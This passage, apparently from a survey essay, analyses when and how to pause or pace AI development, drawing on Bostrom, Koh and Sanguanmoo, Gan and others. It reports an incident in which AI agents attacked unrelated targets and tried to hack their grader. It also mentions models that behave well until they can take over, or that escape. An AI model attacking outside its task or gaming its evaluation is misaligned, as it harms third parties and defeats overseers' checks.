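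These values depend on the loss being irreversible. If people could always switch off a dangerous AI after it had done damage of 20, launching now would be worth 94, and even a perfect test would add only 1.

The value of waiting for a test also depends on how undecided people are. A perfect test is worth only 10 to someone who puts the chance of danger at 1 percent, because it would probably just confirm their decision to launch. It is worth the same to someone who puts the chance at 90 percent and would otherwise not launch, since it would probably confirm that decision too. The test is worth most, about 91, to someone at the break-even probability of about 9 percent. People who are nearly certain that AI would be disastrous therefore have little use for a pause that only tests it and need one that makes it safer.

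### Irreversible losses on both sides

Extinction is permanent, but so is the death of a patient who would have lived if a cure had come sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. Someone who has bought a fishing fleet, for example, can't easily convert it to another use.

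Calling a loss irreversible therefore doesn't show which policy is better. Deaths during a delay can't be undone, but the survivors can still end the delay. In the table, these deaths count against waiting, and if there are enough of them, waiting is a mistake. Extinction also takes away every later choice, so avoiding it has option value as well.

A pause could also destroy options if nobody could end it. wolajacy expects a pause to scare off investors, and mentions how easily the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spooked the markets. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it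 is so valuable.

Suppose that the pause in the example could become permanent, in which case AI would bring neither gain nor loss, and that waiting has no other drawbacks. With the perfect test, the pause is still worthwhile if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 53 percent. The limit falls to about 36 percent with the test that catches half of dangerous systems, and to 10 percent with one that catches only a tenth. Grace can therefore concede a substantial risk that AI development never restarts, provided that people would learn a lot during the pause.

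Halting AI progress can do harm even if progress later restarts. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position, most obviously after losing a lead over rivals.

### The ruin argument

Some people reject such calculations when the possible harm is irreversible and on the largest scale. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) borrow the idea of *ruin* from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who has lost everything can't keep playing to win it back. Anyone who keeps taking bets with a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually, even if each bet seems reasonable on its own.

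If the risk of ruin is 1 percent every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. The chance of ruin is therefore about 63 percent over one century and about 95 percent over three.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. The conclusion follows only if people keep taking the risk. If humanity launches one system with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, survives, and never does anything similar again, the total risk was 1 percent.

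The argument does apply to a single decision if that decision commits people to repeated exposure, for example by creating a system that they must keep under control every year. It also applies if the reason for accepting one risk would equally justify accepting the next. Vredenburgh's series of slightly more advanced AI systems is such a case if people judge each system separately.

Repeated risks can add up to a small total if they shrink fast enough. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and then halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 percent. Safety research might cause such a decline. The argument can also favour taking a risk. Suppose humanity already faced a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and AI would end that risk if it didn't kill everyone first. Building AI with a one-time 1 percent chance of killing everyone would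 then be much safer over a century than not building it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite and so outweighs any finite gain, however unlikely the harm is. This argument has the same flaw as Pascal's appeal to an infinite reward, and the argument from repetition doesn't depend on it.

They apply their principle only to harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. On this basis they would severely limit genetically modified crops but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively contained. The crops are as poor an example here as they were for Gardiner, but the distinction is useful for AI. It separates a hostile system that copied itself across the internet, which could harm almost anyone, from a faulty diagnostic tool, whose harm would stay local.

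They also warn that evidence of ruin always comes too late, because nobody can observe an extinction and then take precautions against it. Before the 2008 financial crash, the data looked so stable that people called the period "the great moderation". Waiting for evidence has option value only if people can find warning signs before the catastrophe itself.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the prospects for finding them have changed. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of the table, he thought a pause then would have been close to waiting and learning nothing.

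By September 2026 Amodei regarded the latest models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He had also become more worried, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which made progress much faster. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

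This is a good reason to expect more from a pause now than from one in 2023, but a pause then might have been more useful than this argument implies. Amodei lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down today. Even without learning anything from the models, governments could have deliberated in 2023 too, and laboratories could have improved their security.

Waiting can reduce a danger as well as reveal it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates progress in making AI safe from the ability to evaluate its risks, and treats restraint as a further factor. Suppose a delay provides no test, but safety research during it cuts the chance of danger from 5 percent to 3 percent. The expected value of launching rises from 45 to 67, so the delay is worthwhile if the value lost by waiting is less than 22. Someone who is sure that AI would be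 dangerous has little to gain from a test but could gain a great deal from this kind of delay.

Amodei proposes *pacing* AI, which means limiting the rate of progress in its capabilities without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great and he believes people can build it safely. He suggests that companies should at first wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

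Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project how much delay this would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median estimates with wide ranges, but the delays are much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years.

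The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to pacing because he thinks slowing down is not enough. He imagines a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver must stop, not just slow to 50. After Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the slower speed in his analogy should have been 85 instead of 50.

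The comparison is fair if the edge could be anywhere and stopping does little harm. But a driver who stops learns where the edge is only if the fog lifts or someone gets out to look. Häggström's case for stopping therefore still needs an answer to Amodei's question. The most plausible answer is that researchers could look for the edge by studying the models they already have.

### Pauses triggered by evidence

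If researchers can learn more from later models, it may be better to wait and pause once those models exist. Under a *conditional pause*, developers continue until a model fails a test agreed in advance, for example by showing that it could copy itself and keep running without human help, and then stop until they can show that the danger won't arise. Supporters argue that researchers would have more powerful models to study during such a pause, and that clear evidence of danger would make the public willing to accept a longer one. A conditional pause should also be easier to agree on in advance, since it doesn't require anyone to stop their current work.

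This argument depends on where information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent learning*, in which information arrives without development, from *dependent learning*, in which only development produces it. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Finding out whether a much more capable system would deceive people may require building it, but researchers can study the inner workings of existing models without developing them further.

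When learning does require development, it matters whether development can be gradual. Suppose a launch at a tenth of full scale brings a tenth of the gain or loss and reveals whether the system is dangerous. Developers could then complete the launch only if the system is safe. The expected value is 0.95 × 100 minus 0.05 × 100, or 90, compared with 45 for launching fully at once. But if a dangerous system would escape and cause the full loss of 1,000 even at a tenth of the scale, the expected value falls back to 45 and the small launch has no advantage. Gradual release is therefore a sensible precaution against local harm but may be useless against systemic harm.

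In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a similar policy, under which a company must halt development if it can't convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

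Westover also doubts that auditors could tell when development had become too dangerous to continue, because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models, and companies might avoid tests that could show their models behaving badly, since a bad result would stop their work. Criminals or foreign governments could also steal an unreleased model. A promise to stop later is harder to believe than an actual slowdown. There might also be too little time to negotiate an international agreement after a warning.

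Westover would therefore set limits now, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. This position still relies partly on evidence, since Westover thinks the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures have already shown that developing AI at maximum speed is unsafe. A supporter of conditional pauses could agree and say that the condition for pausing has been met. The Hugging Face incident suggests that Taleb and colleagues' warning about late evidence is too pessimistic for AI, because misaligned agents can reveal themselves before they are capable of causing ruin. But a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would give no such sign.

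*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that, by default, regulators of new technologies revise their rules as they learn, because information is scarce at first and keeps changing. For extreme risks, it instead recommends identifying possible disasters and using scenarios to plan for them before any signs appear.

### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

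A regulator who waits for evidence must also deal with a company that usually knows more about the technology it is developing and bears only part of the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that in these conditions a little learning can be worse than none.

Suppose that a company would receive the whole gain of 100 if AI is safe but bear only 100 of the 1,000 lost if AI is dangerous. The company will proceed if the chance of danger is below 50 percent, but proceeding is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below about 9 percent. If the chance is 55 percent and nobody can learn more about the danger, the company will not proceed.

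Suppose the company can run a harmless trial that exposes a third of dangerous systems. If the trial exposes nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 45 percent. The company's expected value is now 55 minus 45, or 10, so it proceeds. Society's is 55 minus 450, or −395, so the good result still doesn't justify going ahead.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern *weak optimism*. They think it arises naturally when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the developer more confident. They contrast this with the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They propose a hard limit on the technology's scale, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, with no extra tax below the limit. An optimistic company could pay a tax and carry on, but it couldn't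 go past a hard limit.

In that model, people learn only *by doing*, as the technology grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning *by waiting*, as time passes. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, but learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding a technology that proves dangerous. The regulator sets an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the technology's growth in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might know and however much more it favours risk than society does.

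1. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled the company and had only its own information. It makes this path the limit.
2. No policy can guarantee a better result than that path, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.
3. Under the limit, the company can never go faster than the path.
4. If the company chooses to go slower, it must have a reason to be cautious. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, society would want to slow down for the same reason.
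5. The result is therefore never worse than the regulator's own path, which is the best that any policy can guarantee.

If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. A company therefore can't expect to get softer rules by stopping early. The results still hold if researchers or governments can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safe, as long as this doesn't get easier as the technology grows.

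The guarantee protects against the worst that a company might know or want, but not against every possible error about the danger of AI. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous and a finite estimate of the harm, so it is not applying maximin to extinction. The model also has only one company, which the regulator can observe and stop. A real government may not be able to do either, particularly if the developer is abroad.

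The theorem also does not determine how strict the limit should be. If the regulator thinks danger is likely enough, the permitted growth can be zero, which is a pause. If it falls to zero only later, in response to new evidence of danger, the pause is conditional. Amodei and Häggström could therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about whether AI development should be paused.

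## Models of how long to delay

How long to delay AI depends on how quickly waiting makes it safer and on what people lose in the meantime. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes both in one calculation. It takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today, whereas his earlier "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether and when to build superintelligence to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use.

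### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never building it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

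If the chance of failure is *p*, launching gives an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching is better whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because success would bring a life 35 times as long as the one at stake. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The median forecast of the expert panel described earlier is closer to this second case, with rapid AI progress adding only 16 years to US life expectancy by 2100. The panel was not asked to imagine superintelligence, which might do far more for medicine, but the 1,400 years are still an assumption about what medicine could achieve, not a forecast.

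In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that the calculation would also justify a deal that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that we may have reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress. That reply is fair, but it means the 97 percent figure alone cannot justify a launch.

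### Waiting for safety research

People could also launch later, once researchers have made the system safer. Bostrom first assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the risk is 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two.

His formula for the best launch date amounts to asking, again and again, whether to wait a little longer.

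1. Let *r* be the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *r* × *p*.
2. Let *m* be the chance that a person dies of something else during the year. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5 percent. Such a death loses the long life only if the launch would have worked, so the loss is *m* × (1 − *p*).
3. People also live through the year they spend waiting, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life.
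4. The gain and the loss are equal when *p* = (*m* − 1/1,400)/(*m* + *r*). Above this level we should wait, and below it we should launch.

The table gives this launch level for five rates of safety progress, along with Bostrom's waiting times for four starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk is below | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
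|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is favoured when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of it a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which isn't worthwhile because the loss from ordinary deaths that year is more than twice as large. If research removes 90 percent a year, the risk falls to 5 percent after one year and half a percent after two, so a short wait is enough. The longest delays come at intermediate rates, when research is just productive enough to justify year after year of waiting.

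In the slow case, building superintelligence now means accepting a 50% chance that everyone dies. Gooen doubts that money can buy much safety. On a person-affecting view, that doubt can be a reason to build superintelligence sooner, even though it might seem like a reason not to build it.

The death rate of 2.5 percent also overstates how many people would die during a short wait, so for delays of a few years Bostrom's model favors launching too early. The rate is the right average over people's remaining lives, but the current death rate is much lower because most people are not old. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 percent of humanity, whereas 2.5 percent would be 200 million. With *m* at 0.8 percent and research removing a tenth of the risk a year, the launch level falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so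 the best figure for a delay of a decade or two lies between 0.8 and 2.5 percent.

A smaller benefit has a similar effect. If success would add only 20 years of life, the launch level at the same rate of research is again about 6 percent. Someone starting from a risk of 50 percent should then wait 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

### Discounting and very long lives

Many people care less about their distant future than their near future. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a year of life that begins 23 years from now counts about half as much as one that begins now. The 1,400 years are then worth 33 present years, and the 40 years are worth 18. By Bostrom's formula, this lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent.

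Bostrom then adds the assumptions that life after success would be twice as good as life now and that each extra year adds less value than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he assumes that the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power of 0.74. A life twice as long is then worth about 67 percent more, and 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times as much.

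The next table shows how each step changes the best delay when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| What the model includes | Research removes 1% a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus a life twice as good after success | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
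| Plus a falling value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These assumptions change the recommended delay by no more than about eight months if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, they make the difference between launching now and launching in 29 years. People who disagree about how to value a long life could therefore agree on a date if they were confident that safety research worked quickly.

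A better life after success affects the best length of delay less than we might expect. With a 3 percent discount rate and research that removes 10 percent of the risk a year, waiting is right whenever the risk exceeds 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. This is because a better life gives people more reason both to reach it soon and to avoid dying in the attempt.

None of these adjustments leads to a very safe launch unless research reduces the risk quickly. In the last row of the table, the risk at the best launch date is 48 percent if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 21 percent if it removes 10 percent, and 4 percent if it removes half. The estimates of how people value extra years presumably come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so we should not put much trust in what they imply about lifespans of centuries.

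### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not proceed at a constant rate, because researchers can't study the system that will matter most until someone builds it. Bostrom therefore divides the future into two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards superintelligence. In the second, they have a working system but have not yet deployed it widely, so researchers can examine it and use its abilities to help them. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, followed by diminishing returns.

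In one of his scenarios, developers have such a system today. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five. The best pause usually ends at the end of one of these stages. It lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

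If most of the learning happens after the system exists, it can make sense to build it sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, the first phase would normally last five years, and research would remove 5 percent of the risk each year. If the starting risk is 50 percent and a planner could skip this phase, the best choice in the model is to skip it and then pause for 1.3 years.

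By Bostrom's figures, skipping those five years would raise the extinction risk at launch from about 20 percent to about 26 percent. Those six percentage points amount to roughly 480 million expected deaths, while about 310 million people would die in five years at today's death rate. If we count only deaths, skipping the five years looks like a mistake even for people alive today. It still comes out ahead in his model because he uses a much higher death rate, and because the survivors would start their better lives five years earlier.

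The two-phase model also assumes that a finished system does no harm until its developers launch it. But someone might steal it during the pause, or it might escape. If the system is dangerous before launch, finishing it early is less attractive.

Bostrom next lets people learn how dangerous the system is, so pausing has option value. At the start of the second phase, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90 percent risk will usually fail, but the tests do not distinguish well between risks of 10 and 20 percent.

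With tests, the best policy has no fixed launch date. In the scenario where developers already have the system, the expected pause is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a second scenario, where the five years of middling progress are twice as productive, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

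Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move the work somewhere more secretive. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. Officials might also keep postponing the launch. His formulas include none of these risks, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

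### Who takes the risk and who decides

The best date also differs from person to person. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk a year. By the first formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls below 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is below 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as some philosophers think they should, the best date for everyone would come sooner. The opposing idea that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life would favour a later date. Bostrom rejects it partly because people's doubts about living longer may be about doing so in poor health.

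Because these interests differ so much, it matters who decides. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made a similar objection to the surgery comparison, arguing that the paper leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide on the operation. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs is useful whoever makes the final decision, including the patient. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier point that humanity, unlike a surgical patient, has not consented to the risk.

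The critics also doubt that most people want what Bostrom's model implies they should. Häggström imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000. He expects that most people would find the question absurd and would not accept a chance of 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent. He is guessing, but if he is roughly right, people value extra centuries far less than Bostrom's formula assumes. Someone could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and thinks it is a particularly bad kind when it involves a large chance of killing them.

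Kulveit said the model omits, for example, that people want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI could help by explaining the world better. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

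That omission drew the harshest criticism. Another commenter compared the paper's moral view to that of someone willing to kill anyone in their way to avoid dying, and said that by its reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they aimed to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. The commenter agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. As an example, the commenter said that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive would live happily to the end.

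A third commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked the question in its plainest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Most people probably hold a view between the two extremes, and even modest concern for the future changes the model's result a lot. One reader gave the example of people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6.

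Other readers objected to the baseline, since ordinary medical research might extend people's lives a great deal even if nobody builds superintelligence. Bostrom never estimates how likely that is, but he does calculate how changes in the death rate would affect the best pause. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause in the first two-phase scenario is 6.3 years. It would grow to 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 percent, if medicine reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as developers had a working system. If the death rate doubled instead, perhaps because criminals used AI to make weapons, the pause would shrink to 2.6 years. Some readers also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs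 up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

Häggström's remaining complaint is about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers remember the images of surgery and the harbour. Bostrom did tell commenters that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated view, not as the whole truth. He also agreed that people would plausibly quote the paper misleadingly. The charge seems a little unfair, because Bostrom states the paper's moral view in the abstract, but anyone who quotes the slogan without that view leaves out the premise that supports it.

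### Counting humanity instead of individuals

An *impersonal* view gives weight to everyone who might come to exist. In its simplest version, only humanity's survival matters. Binder (2021) models this version by comparing the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the danger that some other disaster will destroy humanity first. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the rate at which other disasters threaten extinction.

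If research reduces the launch risk at a constant rate *r*, this means launching when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*). This is almost the formula for individuals, but *m* is now humanity's annual chance of extinction rather than a person's annual chance of death. The Stern Review's figure of 10 percent per century gives an *m* of about 0.1 percent. The table compares the two views for a starting risk of 50 percent.

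| Risk removed each year | Individuals (*m* = 2.5%) | Humanity (*m* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, until risk is 9% |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years, until risk is 19% | Wait 38 years, until risk is 0.9% |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow. On the impersonal view, slow progress is a reason to wait for generations, even though everyone now alive would die before the launch.

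The impersonal view does not always favour long delays. If other disasters posed a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the best delay in the second row would fall from 38 years to about 17. If safety research made no progress, Binder's planner would launch immediately at any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity. This conclusion assumes that the background risk never falls. A society that could make itself safer without superintelligence would have no reason to launch when extinction was almost certain.

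Both of these models ignore wealth. Jones (2024) asks how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden explains in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) that the planner in the simplest version chooses in advance how long to leave the AI on, and growth stops when it is off.

Leaving the AI on for another year makes people richer but puts everything they already have at risk. Suppose that each year it runs, the AI adds 10 percent to consumption and has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Considering only the lives people lead once it is off, the planner should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today, how soon that ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

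| How well-being rises with wealth | Run the AI for | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the one before | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |

The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both rows, so two planners who agree about the technology could still accept very different amounts of danger. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who demands almost complete safety, is an extreme case of the second row. Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model would tolerate far more risk if AI also reduced mortality. This makes sense because longer lives are the same kind of benefit as the lives at risk, whereas extra consumption is not. It also helps explain why Bostrom's own thresholds are so high, since he assumes that success brings centuries of life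 as well as more money.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Governments are more likely to make promises than to calculate the best date. They might promise that the danger will never exceed some level and that AI will never be delayed by more than some period. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

The scenario builds on the AI Futures Project's example described earlier, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator promises that the total risk from three companies will stay below about 4.8 percent a month, and that no stage will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The risk limit is not very strict, since a year at that level would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

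The 57 percent threshold mentioned earlier follows from a short calculation.

1. Without safety research, the danger from merely operating the final model would be about 57 times the limit.
2. Research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development would have taken plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
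5. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

A company that followed step 3 literally would have no computing power left to develop AI, so Gan also describes a schedule that would work. For the first 12 months, the company does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. With this schedule, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

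This schedule puts the pause at the beginning, while Bostrom puts it near the end. They differ partly because Gan counts the danger from existing systems, even when nobody is improving them. In the full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. From about month 16, pausing for another month with the usual amount of safety research would add more danger than it removed.

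Gan also tests two conditions that would favour a later pause. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects and as Amodei says has already happened, and lessons from weaker models might go out of date. If research became three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge were lost, the best time to begin a year's pause would be month nine. That pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate one. If only one of the conditions held, the best start would be within about two months. An early pause therefore reduces the risk almost as much even when conditions favour a late one, but it does not by itself keep the danger below Gan's monthly limit.

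We can also put Gan's assumption about research into Bostrom's first formula. At the usual level of effort, research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger each month, or about 64 percent a year. If the risk starts at 75 percent, a planner who cared only about people alive today would wait about 3.4 years. Gan's 12-month deadline is much shorter because Gan bases it on how quickly a rival could catch up, not on how many patients would die.

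The table shows which assumptions push each model towards speed or delay.

| Model | What it counts | Towards speed | Towards delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | Years of life for people alive today | Success adds centuries of life | Success adds only decades; people discount the future |
| Bostrom, with safety progress | The same | A high death rate; very slow or very fast safety research | A high starting risk with research of middling speed |
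| Bostrom, two phases | The same, adjusted for quality and discounting | Most learning comes after the system exists | Medicine extends lives without superintelligence |
| Binder | Humanity's survival | High risk of extinction from other causes | Low risk from other causes |
| Jones | Well-being from consumption | Extra consumption keeps its value; AI also saves lives | Extra consumption quickly loses its value |
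| Gan | A limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay | A rival close behind; highly productive safety research | A strict risk limit; less productive safety research |

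## Decisions that depend on rivals

Most of the models so far assume a single planner who can slow AI down everywhere. A real government can slow only the companies it regulates, and companies in other countries may carry on. Gan limited delay to 12 months to account for this problem. US officials often treat the problem as a reason not to slow down at all.

### The argument from rivalry

The argument is that restraint by one side only hands the lead to the other. It has four premises.

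1. The rival will carry on if we stop.
2. A lead in AI is decisive, so whoever holds it can dominate the other side.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra danger from racing.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement to stop together.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times that he didn't know whether the government could pause AI, because China might not pause too. The Pentagon's January 2026 warning against moving too slowly reflects the same fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thinks Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

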